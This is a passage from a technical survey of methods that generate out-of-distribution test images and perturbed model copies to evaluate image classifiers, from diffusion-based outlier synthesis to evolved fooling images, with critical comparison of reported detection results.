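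Dream-OOD lowered a ResNet-34's average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 48.7% without outliers to 38.8%. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations in a trained classifier and needs no outliers, reached 41.2%, so Dream-OOD's advantage over the best simple alternative is small. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where the FPR95 fell from 80.2% to 40.3%. Training on 300,000 real images gave a worse FPR95 of 54.3% but a slightly better AUROC of 91.3%.

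### NCIS and the diffusion model's own vectors

Dream-OOD's image encoder and the diffusion model are separate networks. A vector at the edge of the encoder's clusters need not be one from which Stable Diffusion draws an unusual image. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the diffusion model itself to locate the training images. Their method, NCIS, looks for the prompt vector $e$ with which the model best predicts the noise in noisy copies of an image:

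$$\min_e\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon(x_t, t, e)\rVert^2$$

The search starts from the class name's vector and stops after three updates, so the result stays close to that class. Even with so few updates, the search took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors for CIFAR-100.

Next, Doorenbos and colleagues train an invertible network that gives each vector new coordinates, some of which should be almost zero for images of the same class. The network's design preserves volume, so it cannot achieve this by shrinking all its outputs. They then fit a normal distribution to each class in the new coordinates, draw an improbable point from it, convert the point back into a prompt vector and generate an image.

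The method adds a number $\lambda$ to the variance of every coordinate, and the distance from the data depends on $\lambda$. In the main experiments, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. This hardly changes a coordinate with a variance of $10^{-2}$, but it multiplies the standard deviation of one with a variance of $10^{-6}$ by about 3.3. The surrogate therefore has the wrong spread mainly in the directions where the real images of a class hardly differ.

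Lowering $\lambda$ to about $10^{-6}$ produced images closer to the data and improved detection. Below that, the images became too similar to the training data and detection got worse. Higher values gave more obvious outliers, which were less useful for training.

With ResNet-34 and the same test sets as Dream-OOD, NCIS had an average FPR95 of 33.9% and an AUROC of 93.3% on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, where the test sets were SVHN, Places365, LSUN, iSUN and Textures, the figures were 10.8% and 97.5%. The CIFAR-100 outliers included a leopard-print boot, generated from the class "leopard", and a green clay hamster. A classifier should abstain on the boot, but "hamster" is a defensible answer for the clay hamster, so a tester can't expect the same response to both.

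### SONA and the unchanged background

Dream-OOD and NCIS start each image from pure noise, so the background can change along with the object. If every outlier also has an unfamiliar background, a detector can identify outliers by background alone. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) starts from a real training image instead. Its method, SONA, adds noise up to a chosen step and then denoises the image under altered guidance. In one example, SONA turns a photograph of a barn into an image of an airliner.

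At each step, SONA compares $\psi$ for the old class with $\psi$ for a new one, usually an ImageNet class that the detector doesn't know. A mask $M_S$ marks the positions where $\psi$ is largest, which Yoon and colleagues take to carry the meaning, and a mask $M_N$ marks those where it is smallest, mostly background. The guidance then becomes

$$\Delta = -M_S^{\text{old}}\,\psi^{\text{old}} + M_N^{\text{old}}\,\psi^{\text{old}} + M_S^{\text{new}}\,(1-M_N^{\text{old}})\,\psi^{\text{new}}.$$

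From left to right, the terms remove the old object, preserve its background, and add the new object wherever it doesn't overlap that background. The model adds $s\Delta$ to the noise estimate it makes without a prompt.

The starting step determines how much of the original photograph remains. With too little noise, the result is almost identical to the original, and a detector trained on it as an outlier learns to reject normal images. With too much noise, the background also changes and the image becomes a far outlier. When Yoon and colleagues applied guidance to the whole image without masks, detection was best at step 25 of 50 and worse at earlier and later steps. With masks, detection was good at every step and best when they chose the step at random for each image.

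That stability makes training easier but removes a control that a tester would want. Yoon and colleagues used LPIPS, a distance between the features of two images, to measure how different each outlier looked from its original. The distance grew steadily with the starting step under unmasked guidance but barely changed under SONA. An engineer who wants a series of images that differ more and more from the original might do better with unmasked guidance.

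Yoon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. Their near OOD test sets were NINCO, the hand-checked collection by Bitterwolf and colleagues, and SSB-hard, which has 980 classes that closely resemble those of ImageNet. The far OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. They chiefly report AUROC:

| Training | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 82.5% | 90.9% |
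| Real outliers (Outlier Exposure) | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SONA outliers only | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| SONA outliers and an extra loss | 88.4% | 95.9% |

The extra loss discourages the network from computing similar features for an outlier and its source photograph. Most of the improvement remains without this loss, so it comes mainly from the outliers themselves. Dream-OOD's outliers made near-OOD detection worse than using no outliers.

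Preserving the background was the most important part of the guidance. Unmasked guidance gave an AUROC of 82.9% on near OOD images. Removing the old object and adding the new one, without actively preserving the background, raised this to 84.6%, and adding the term that preserves the background raised it to 88.4%. The choice of new class mattered less, since prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, still gave an AUROC of 87.3%.

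The detector did much worse when Yoon and colleagues added corrupted, artistic and newly collected images of the known classes to the normal test images. Average AUROC dropped to 58.2% on near OOD and 70.7% on far OOD. Both were the best averages among the methods they compared, but 58.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The detector's attention to the object in ordinary photographs evidently didn't carry over to unusual images of the known classes.

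Being able to compare each outlier with its source photograph helps testers. If a classifier labels both pictures a barn, although the outlier clearly shows an airliner, it may be relying on the field around the barn. Dream-OOD provides no matching photograph for this comparison.

### GOOD and guidance from a classifier

*GOOD* (2025) keeps the ordinary prompt with the class name and changes the image during denoising. After each step, the method passes the diffusion model's estimate of the finished image to a trained classifier, computes an anomaly score and nudges the image to raise that score. Generating the outliers requires no further training.

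The method uses two scores. At the level of the image, it uses the energy

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)},$$

which is high when all the class scores are low. Energy contains information that softmax confidence discards. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 and scores of 4, 2 and 2 both give a confidence of 79%, but their energies are −2.24 and −4.24. At the level of features, the method uses the distance from the image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image. Raising the energy tends to make the whole scene abstract, with strange colours and materials. Raising the feature distance keeps the picture realistic but adds rare details, such as an odd pattern in a cat's fur.

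Two step sizes set the distance from the data. $\rho$ scales the change to the noisy image, and $\mu$ scales the change to the estimated finished image. Small steps may produce images indistinguishable from normal ones, while large steps produce images so easy to separate that the detector learns only a loose boundary. The researchers therefore use a range of settings. For energy, they combine five values of $\rho$ with five of $\mu$, from 0.1 to 5, and generate five images per class at each of the 25 settings. Along with seven settings for the feature distance, this gives 23,000 images, compared with 100,000 for Dream-OOD. Each image takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one.

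A tester could use the 25 settings as a ready-made scale. Larger steps moved the average energy further from that of normal images, and $\rho$ had more effect than $\mu$. But the classifier that measured this energy also steered the images, so the shift is only weak evidence that the images look progressively less like the class.

Steering with the network under test would also lead the search away from that network's most confident mistakes, as Lee's objective does. An engineer could steer with a different classifier, but two networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

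On ImageNet-100, the reported FPR95 is 17.7%, about half that of NCIS. Much of this comes from a new way of scoring test images, as the ablation makes clear:

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| Outliers from the energy score | 32.2% | 92.3% |
| Outliers from the feature distance | 32.9% | 92.0% |
| Both kinds of outliers | 30.8% | 92.8% |
| Both kinds, with the new detection score | 17.7% | 96.3% |

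The outliers account for about 18 points of the improvement in FPR95 and the new detection score for 13. That score is a weighted average of energy and feature distance. To set the weight, the method compares the feature distances of the whole test set with those of a held-out set of normal images. A detector therefore needs a batch of inputs before it can score any of them, and the weight depends on how many in the batch are anomalous. The other methods score each input separately.

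### Which figures can be compared

The detection results for ImageNet-100 are the easiest to compare because Dream-OOD, NCIS and *GOOD* all use ResNet-34 and the same four OOD test sets. Without the new score, *GOOD* has a lower FPR95 than NCIS (30.8% against 33.9%) but a slightly lower AUROC (92.8% against 93.3%), so neither source of outliers is clearly better. Du and colleagues also tested Lee's GAN on these data and found an FPR95 of 85.4%, far worse than using no outliers.

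Even here the training differed. Du and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, Doorenbos and colleagues for 20 at a lower learning rate, and *GOOD* fine-tuned an already trained classifier for 50. Both later papers take their Dream-OOD results from the original paper, so those results reflect the original training setup.

The CIFAR-100 results are less comparable. The table in *GOOD* gives an FPR95 of 19.5% and omits NCIS, which had reported 10.8%. *GOOD* also starts from a stronger classifier, with an FPR95 of 48.3% before any outliers are used, compared with 80.2% for the ordinary classifier in Du and colleagues' table. A lower final figure may therefore reflect the stronger classifier rather than better outliers.

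SONA's figures come from a different experiment, with a smaller network, different known classes and harder test sets. Results for the same method can also differ between papers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, Dream-OOD has an AUROC of 87.0% in Du and colleagues' paper and 96.2% in Yoon and colleagues'. On Places365, the two figures are 79.9% and 87.4%. These differences are larger than most of the gains the papers claim.

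### Resizing and the bias towards low-level statistics

Stable Diffusion usually generates images of 512 by 512 pixels, which must be shrunk to 32 by 32 for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each region and drops the rest, which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother image. The choice of method doesn't change the object in the picture, so it should have little effect on a detector that responds to meaning.

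Doorenbos and colleagues found that it mattered more than any of their improvements to the outliers. They trained detectors on 6,400 outliers each and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

| Resizing in training | Image vectors | Sampling | Average FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Dream-OOD | Dream-OOD | 48.8% |
| Bilinear | Dream-OOD | Dream-OOD | 33.5% |
| Bilinear | Dream-OOD | Normal distribution | 29.5% |
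| Bilinear | NCIS | Normal distribution | 20.2% |
| Bilinear | NCIS | Invertible network | 18.6% |
| Either, at random | NCIS | Invertible network | 12.8% |

Changes in resizing account for 21 of the 36 points between the top and bottom rows. NCIS still beats Dream-OOD, 18.6% to 33.5%, when both use bilinear resizing, so its outliers are better for training. But Doorenbos and colleagues overstate the effect of outlier quality by attributing their whole lead over Dream-OOD to it.

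Detectors trained with synthetic outliers performed much worse when the resizing method used in training differed from the one used in testing. Detectors trained without synthetic outliers were unaffected. This suggests that outlier synthesis is biased towards low-level image statistics, meaning that the detector learns the fine texture of the pixels more than what the picture shows. Choosing between the two resizing methods at random during training makes texture a less reliable clue.

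The same bias may explain an odd result on CIFAR-100. Dream-OOD's detector accepted only 1.1% of the images in iSUN but 70.9% of those in Places365, although both datasets contain photographs of scenes. A plausible cause is that the two sets of photographs were shrunk differently. *GOOD* also reports better CIFAR-100 results with a diffusion model that generates images at 128 by 128 pixels than with one that generates them at 512 by 512 (an FPR95 of 19.5% against 25.7%), and suggests that this is partly because resizing the smaller images loses less information.

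The finding concerns detectors trained on generated images. A network trained without such images can't have memorised their texture, but unfamiliar texture can still change its response. If it gives the clay hamster a high anomaly score, the reason may be the clay or the resizing, and the test image alone isn't enough to tell which.

An engineer can check whether a test is measuring traces of the generator by using control images. The same diffusion model draws the known classes from unaltered prompts, and the engineer resizes the results in the same way and runs them through the network. If the controls get anomaly scores as high as the outliers do, the test has mostly measured traces of the generator. Ordinary prompts make imperfect controls. Du and colleagues found that they produce pictures centred on the object and unlike typical ImageNet photographs, while Dream-OOD images generated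 with a small variance resembled the training data more closely. With SONA, the engineer could add the same amount of noise to the same photograph and denoise it under its own class name, which should leave the change of object as the main difference.

Resizing each outlier in both ways is also worthwhile. If the network's answer changes, the engineer has found a sensitivity to resizing, which may itself be a fault but is little evidence of how the network handles unknown objects.

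Steering an image generator away from the known classes can't establish what the resulting outlier depicts. Dream-OOD and NCIS select unusual vectors before generating images, and neither checks whether the finished image still shows the known class. The 2026 method in *Beyond Empirical Support* does check its candidates. Doorenbos and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion's fixed image decoder limits how realistic the outliers can be in fields such as medical imaging, where an engineer would need a diffusion model trained on that kind of image.

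## Perturbed copies of the network under test

Unlike the surrogates described so far, which imitate the training data, those in this section imitate the network under test. Altering the activations inside a generator produces new images directly, but altering the weights of a classifier's copy only changes its outputs on existing images. To get test inputs, an engineer can work out what change to the input would have the same effect as the change to the weights, or search for inputs on which the network and its copy disagree.

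### A change of weights as a change of input

The first idea comes from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, who used it to train detectors. They multiply a layer's weight matrix $W$ by $I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $A$ is the perturbation. For a first layer that receives the input $x$,

$$W(I+A)x = Wx', \qquad x' = (I+A)x.$$

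The perturbed layer gives the same output for $x$ as the original layer gives for $x'$. For example, let $x = (2, 1)$ and $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0)$, which raises the first number by half and leaves the second unchanged. Then $x' = (3, 1)$. If the original layer has a single unit with weights $(1, 1)$, it outputs 3 for $x$ and 4 for $x'$. The perturbed weights are $(1.5, 1)$, which also give 4 for $x$.

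The same $A$ acts on every input, so one perturbation transforms a whole dataset. The size of the change depends on the input. For example, $(4, 1)$ becomes $(6, 1)$, while $(0, 1)$ does not change. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from changes in the inputs to changes in the weights. For a single unit, adding $\epsilon$ to the input has the same effect as multiplying each weight by $1 + \epsilon/x$. This factor depends on $x$, so reproducing the same patch of glare on every photograph would require a different weight change for each photograph. For a whole network, the paper proves only an upper limit on the loss for corrupted images. It uses the result to train classifiers that cope better with corruption.

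Wang and colleagues' theorem covers networks made of ReLU layers in which every layer is perturbed, with weights $W(I+\alpha A)$ for some strength $\alpha > 0$. It states that this is equivalent to transforming the inputs, and that the transformed inputs follow a different distribution from the originals if two conditions hold:

- Every eigenvalue of each $A$ is greater than zero, which means roughly that the perturbation stretches the data in all directions.
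- Every weight matrix is square and invertible.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The matrix in the example has an eigenvalue of zero, yet it changes any dataset whose first number isn't always zero.

The proof moves each perturbation down through the network until it reaches the input. A perturbation $A$ of one layer becomes $W^{-1}AW$ in the layer below, where $W$ is the lower layer's weight matrix. This step is exact if all the ReLU units in between are active before and after the change, because the layers are then linear. Otherwise it is an approximation, and the proof shows only that an input transformation can approximate the perturbation.

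Real classifiers don't meet the second condition, because a network that turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores can't consist only of square matrices. Suppose a first layer sends one positive number $x$ to two units, each with a weight of 1, so the next layer always receives $(x, x)$. Perturbing that next layer can make it respond as if it had received $(x, 2x)$. No input to the network produces that pair, so the perturbation has no equivalent input.

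Another limitation is that the theorem shows only that the distribution of the transformed inputs has changed, not that the inputs are anomalous. For example, brightening every photograph in a dataset changes its distribution, but the brighter photographs may still be ordinary.

### Finding the worst perturbation

Outlier Exposure trains a classifier on a fixed set of real outliers, which may look nothing like the anomalies it later meets. Wang and colleagues want to train on the outliers that the network handles worst, which they define by its worst regret:

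$$\sup_{D}\Big[L(h; D) - \inf_{h'} L(h'; D)\Big]$$

Here $L(h; D)$ is the Outlier Exposure loss of the network $h$ on a distribution of outliers $D$. Regret is the part of that loss that a better network $h'$ could have avoided, so outliers on which every network would do badly don't dominate the search.

Nobody can search all distributions, so the method searches perturbations of the network instead. It adds a perturbation $P$ to the weights, giving $W + \alpha P$. This is easier to program than the multiplicative version and matches it if $P = WA$. Finding the best network for each $P$ would also be too slow, so the method estimates the regret. It multiplies all the class scores by a number $\sigma$ and uses the squared derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma$, at $\sigma = 1$, as the estimate.

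For one image, the derivative is the average class score weighted by the softmax probabilities, minus the plain average. It is zero when all the scores are equal. Its square is 0.82 for scores of 2, 0 and 0, and 6.4 for scores of 4, 0 and 0. In effect, the search is for a change of weights that makes the network confident about the outliers.

Each training step after a warm-up period with ordinary Outlier Exposure has four parts:

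1. Start from $P = 0$ and estimate the regret on a batch of real outliers.
2. Move $P$ one step in the direction that raises the estimate, and rescale it to length 1.
3. Average $P$ with the perturbations from earlier steps, because a single batch gives a noisy answer.
4. Update the network to lower its ordinary loss on normal images and its outlier loss at the perturbed weights.

### What the detection results support

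Wang and colleagues used TinyImageNet as the training outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and part of a larger ImageNet collection for ImageNet. They tested on other datasets, such as SVHN, Places365 and Textures. Their main comparison gives their own detector a different anomaly score, based on the largest class score before the softmax. Their appendix reports both methods with both scores, and the table shows the average FPR95:

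| Normal data | Outlier Exposure, softmax confidence | Outlier Exposure, largest class score | Wang's method, softmax confidence | Wang's method, largest class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 36.0% | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet | 73.8% | 71.3% | 65.2% | 59.8% |

The method is better in every comparison, but about half of its claimed 20-point gain on CIFAR-100 comes from changing the score. Five repeated runs on CIFAR-100 averaged 29.3%, so differences of a few points in these experiments are not very reliable. On near OOD inputs, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, FPR95 fell from 53.6% to 41.6%. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

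Wang and colleagues credit the gains to the transformed outliers, but some of their other results fit this explanation poorly. A change of weights resembles a change of input most closely in the early layers, yet when they perturbed only the first of the network's three blocks, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 35.8%, practically the same as for Outlier Exposure with the same score. Perturbing only the last block gave 32.5%, and perturbing the whole network gave 25.3%. Wang and colleagues argue that perturbing every block works better because more layers allow a greater change in the data, but their lemma on this point only establishes that some deeper network allows a greater change.

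Some of the improvement may also come from more stable weights rather than from the images. Trinh and colleagues describe sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss at the worst weights within a short distance of the current ones. Its rationale is that networks whose loss stays low around their weights tend to do better on new data. Wang and colleagues tried a version of their method that maximises the loss instead of the regret, which is nearly the same technique applied to outliers. It reached an FPR95 of 30.3%, compared with 25.7% for the regret version in the same experiment.

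The strength of the perturbation also matters. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, FPR95 was 53.2%, worse than with no perturbation. It was 27.3% at 0.01 and 32.7% at 0.0001, and choosing $\alpha$ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 gave 25.2%. Random perturbations also did reasonably well, at about 33%, so searching for the worst perturbation lowers FPR95 by roughly 7 points.

Wang and colleagues never compute or display a transformed input. They assume that the transformed outliers are still outliers, since nothing in the objective pulls them towards normal data. Training doesn't require the transformed inputs, because perturbing the weights has the same effect as transforming the input, but a tester needs an actual input to run through the unaltered network.

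In a simple case the tester can recover one. If the first layer is fully connected and its rows of weights are linearly independent, the smallest change that reproduces the effect of $P$ is

$$x' = x + \alpha W^{\dagger} P x,$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square. The tester would freeze the network, search for a $P$ that makes it confident on known outliers, and compute $x'$ for each of them. Some pixels may fall outside the permitted range, and clipping them weakens the effect. First convolutional layers often output more numbers than they receive, in which case an exact $x'$ may not exist. The tester could then search for the image that comes closest, and would have to look at it to see whether it is still an anomaly.

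### Searching for disagreement

The second approach produces test inputs directly, by searching for inputs on which the network under test and an inexact copy differ most. Suppose the network has weights $(1, 0)$, so it outputs $x_1$, and the copy has weights $(1, 2)$, so it outputs $x_1 + 2x_2$. In the training data, $x_2$ is always within 0.1 of zero. The two outputs differ by $2|x_2|$, which is at most 0.2 on the training data but 6 when $x_2 = 3$. The search therefore leads away from the training data, along a direction in which the data hardly constrained the weights.

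Comparing the network with a perturbed copy works only if the copy is accurate on the training data. A copy with weights $(3, 0)$ differs from the network by $2|x_1|$, which can be large for ordinary inputs. An engineer who perturbs weights at random should keep only the copies whose outputs on the training data barely change. Comparing against one copy also tests only the directions in which its weights differ from the original's, so it is better to use several copies with different perturbations.

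A change of class is a weaker signal than a large difference in output. If both models classify positive outputs as "yes" and negative ones as "no", they assign different classes to the input $(-0.1, 0.1)$, where the outputs are −0.1 and 0.1. That input may be quite normal but lies near the boundary between the classes.

DAEGEN, the tool from *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, searches for such nearby disagreements, and its authors used it purely for testing. It starts from a real image $x$ and repeatedly sets one random pixel to a random value. It keeps the change if it raises

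$$|f_1(x') - f_2(x')| - c\,\lVert x' - x\rVert,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the outputs of the two networks and $c$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. It stops at the first image on which the networks disagree, or when it has used up its budget of queries. It needs only the networks' outputs, so it also works on a network whose weights the tester can't see. The second network can be an existing model for the same task or a new one trained on the first network's answers.

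The search succeeded for every starting image from MNIST and a driving dataset, and for 99.2% of those from ImageNet, where it took about 950 queries on average. Simba and Tremba, which attack a single network, produced disagreements on 73.1% and 76.9% of the ImageNet images. These experiments used separately trained networks, such as ResNet34 and VGG16, rather than perturbed copies.

DAEGEN's images are mostly unsuitable as OOD inputs because the network should still recognise them, as it would lightly corrupted photographs. Setting $c = 0$ removes the penalty for distance, but random pixel changes would then tend to produce static rather than unfamiliar objects.

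*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) needs no starting image because it searches the input vectors of a GAN. Its genetic algorithm looks for images that make two models disagree and that differ from one another. For eight pairs of image classifiers, it found on average four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz, an earlier tool that alters existing images, within the same budget. The GAN keeps most images realistic, which suits the task of choosing between two models, but it also limits how far the search can go from the training data. *DiffGAN* also uses the images to train a model that predicts which of the two classifiers to trust.

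### Whole distributions of revealing inputs

A single disagreement may be a fluke. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, generate thousands of inputs that share a behaviour, so that an engineer can compare them with ordinary data. They write the behaviour as a function $G(x)$ that is low when the model shows it, and draw samples from

$$p(x) \propto e^{-G(x)/\tau}.$$

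The temperature $\tau$ sets the balance between strong examples and varied ones. Sampling works like gradient descent on $G$ with random noise, except that some steps are rejected so that the samples follow the intended distribution. When the goal is to find inputs on which two binary classifiers disagree, $G$ is the loss of one model, with the opposite of the other model's prediction as the label. An extra term can keep the samples near a chosen input.

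In a small demonstration, the training data formed two concentric rings and both models were support vector machines, a kind of classifier that predates deep learning. The two models disagreed near the centre of the rings, where there were no training points.

A larger experiment used 10,459 applications for home equity credit, each with 23 features. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, classified 71.8% of the test cases correctly, and logistic regression classified 70.5% correctly. The two models disagreed on 5.5% of the test cases and on 90.1% of the generated ones. Compared with real applicants, the generated ones had fewer accounts in total and more accounts opened in the past 12 months, and for many the most recent account was much older. An applicant who has opened no account for two years can't have opened several in the past year, so some generated applicants may be impossible.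 Kıral and colleagues suggest adding constraints between features in future work.

In another experiment, they generated wines that a decision tree assigned to one region with certainty, while a random forest, which combines many such trees, split its prediction between three regions. The tree used only the colour. On average, the wines had a colour intensity closest to that of the second region, a proline (an amino acid) level similar to the first region's, and total phenols similar to the third's. These wines are useful near-OOD inputs because they combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way.

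For images, Kıral and colleagues search the latent codes of a variational autoencoder instead of the pixels. If the sampler searched pixels directly, it could settle on unrecognizable images, because $G$ can be low for those too. Their inputs that make two digit classifiers disagree include shapes with features of both a 0 and a 1. As with SINVAD's ambiguous digits, the correct label is often unclear.

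The framework can also replace the second model with many perturbed copies of the network under test, whose weights follow a normal distribution centred on the trained values. $G$ is low where the copies tend to give a different answer from the original network. These are not necessarily the inputs for which the network's prediction is uncertain. On the credit data, Kıral and colleagues compared them with inputs to which the network gave about equal probability for both classes. Inputs in the two groups had similar numbers of accounts, but those sensitive to weight changes had a much wider range of recent credit enquiries.

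A search for inputs that are sensitive to weight perturbations favours extreme inputs unless the engineer limits their size. Adding independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each weight of a linear model makes its output for an input $x$ vary with standard deviation $s\lVert x\rVert$. The easiest way to find a sensitive input is then to scale one up, and the result is weak evidence of which directions the training data left unconstrained.

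### Why neither disagreement nor agreement settles who is right

Disagreement doesn't identify the faulty model. At the input $(1, 3)$, the network with weights $(1, 0)$ outputs 1 and the copy with weights $(1, 2)$ outputs 7. The network is right if the correct rule is $x_1$, the copy is right if it is $x_1 + 2x_2$, and both are wrong if it is $x_1 + x_2$, which gives 4. These rules differ by at most 0.2 on the training inputs, so slightly noisy training data can't show which one is correct.

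The same problem arises with real models. Some of DAEGEN's images caused only one of the two networks to err, and others caused both to err in different ways. The credit models have only two classes, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The accuracies imply that XGBoost, the better model, was right in only about 62% of the disagreements on the test set. For an OOD image that shows no known class, both answers are wrong.

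Agreement is weak evidence too. Suppose that $x_1$ never exceeds 1 in the training data, and that the correct output equals $x_1$ up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $(5, 0)$, the network and the copy both output 5, which is wrong by 4. They share the weight that causes the error, so a search for disagreement will never find it. The credit models agreed on 94.5% of the test cases, but by the same arithmetic, both were wrong on about 26% of all cases.

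A perturbed copy is especially likely to repeat the original's mistakes because it inherits most of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images made two models disagree. If the images did fool one model, the other almost always gave the same wrong answer. Independently trained networks with different designs share fewer errors, but they may still learn the same misleading pattern from the same data.

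The engineer therefore needs another source of correct answers. One source is labelled photographs, which Kıral and colleagues used to test a ResNet50 classifier without a second model. They generated images that the network classified as goldfish and noticed that nearly all contained orange. To check whether the network relied on colour, they tested it on 50 real photographs of goldfish. It recognised 48 in their original colours, 34 in greyscale and 31 with red and blue swapped. It recognised 48 of 50 zebras both in colour and in greyscale.

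## Generators that know nothing of the training data

Most of the generators described so far had learned from the training data or from similar images, and some of their outputs showed a known class. A generator built for other content, or for no particular content, seldom produces images of a known class. If it draws a cartoon face, a classifier of animals and vehicles should clearly abstain. Such a generator is not a surrogate for the training data or the network under test, and most of its outputs are far OOD.

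### Evolved patterns

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures, using a trained classifier to score them. They hoped to produce recognisable pictures, but got ones that the classifier labelled with near certainty and people could not recognise.

Their evolutionary algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the classifier assigns the new image a higher confidence for any class than it did the image stored for that class, the new image replaces the stored one.

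They ran this search on two kinds of image. Directly encoded images begin as random noise and change pixel by pixel, so they look like static. The others come from a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Its functions, such as sine waves, produce repeated and symmetrical shapes.

On an MNIST classifier, both kinds reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, static reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes passed 99%. CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%.

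Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only has to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not a whole object. Some of these features are common to several networks. When they ran the patterns through a second AlexNet, trained from a different random start, it gave 64% of them the same label as the first, but both networks gave that label with over 99% confidence for only 6%.

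"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also added the patterns to the training data as an extra class. On MNIST this gave no lasting protection, and new searches still reached a median confidence of 99.15% after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures, which people had bred on a website, into the extra class. It had learned to detect the generator's style, so the improvement may not extend to other meaningless images.

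### Simple pixel changes on newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and added a simpler search, also called SPOOF. It starts from a black image. At each step, it gives one random pixel a random value in one colour channel and keeps the change if the network's confidence in a chosen class rises. The table compares the three searches, each with a budget of 50,000 queries per class. The hours are for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

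| Network | Search | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN patterns | 99.2% | 98.7% | 73.8 |
| AlexNet | Static | 99.9% | 99.1% | 1.9 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.9% | 89.1% | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN patterns | 81.8% | 97.1% | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Static | 79.5% | 96.4% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN patterns | 92.4% | 99.7% | 77.8 |
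| ViT-B/16 | Static | 99.5% | 100% | 6.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.6% | 100% | 1.7 |

SPOOF's finished images are almost entirely black, with 1.3% to 3.6% of their pixels changed. Some difficult classes pulled its mean confidence below the median, to 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50. The mean on ViT-B/16 was 99%. Gupta and colleagues call this network the easiest to fool, but results from one transformer are weak evidence about transformers in general.

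Static seemed nearly harmless in 2014 because the search stopped too soon. In the repeat, static reached a median confidence of 25.9% on AlexNet with the original budget of about 8,000 queries per class, and 99.9% with 50,000. The shorter run still fooled 65% of the classes despite its low median, so a class can count as "fooled" without high confidence.

To see whether retraining helped, Gupta and colleagues added 10,000 fooling images to each network's training data as an extra class. They then ran the searches again, giving SPOOF three times its earlier budget because confidence was still rising. The table shows the median confidence before and after retraining. The CPPN figures come from a shorter search than those above.

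| Network | CPPN patterns | Static | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.7% | 96.9% → 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 98.0% → 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% → 75.4% | 99.5% → 99.95% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly helped in only one of the nine cases, ResNet-50 against static. We can't tell from the SPOOF column how much retraining slowed that search, because of the larger budget. Gupta and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of each network. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole ImageNet network on the enlarged data and got a much bigger improvement, so more thorough retraining might have worked better here too.

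### Faces that a classifier labels as airplanes

A working camera seldom produces static or a nearly black image with coloured specks. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs and tested them on images with more natural content. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of human faces or on cartoon faces, then searched its input vectors for an image that a classifier assigned to a chosen, unrelated class, such as "airplane".

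When the search could use the classifier's weights, it succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on average. When it could use only the outputs, with at most 25,000 queries, it succeeded in 83% to 97% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 92% on traffic signs.

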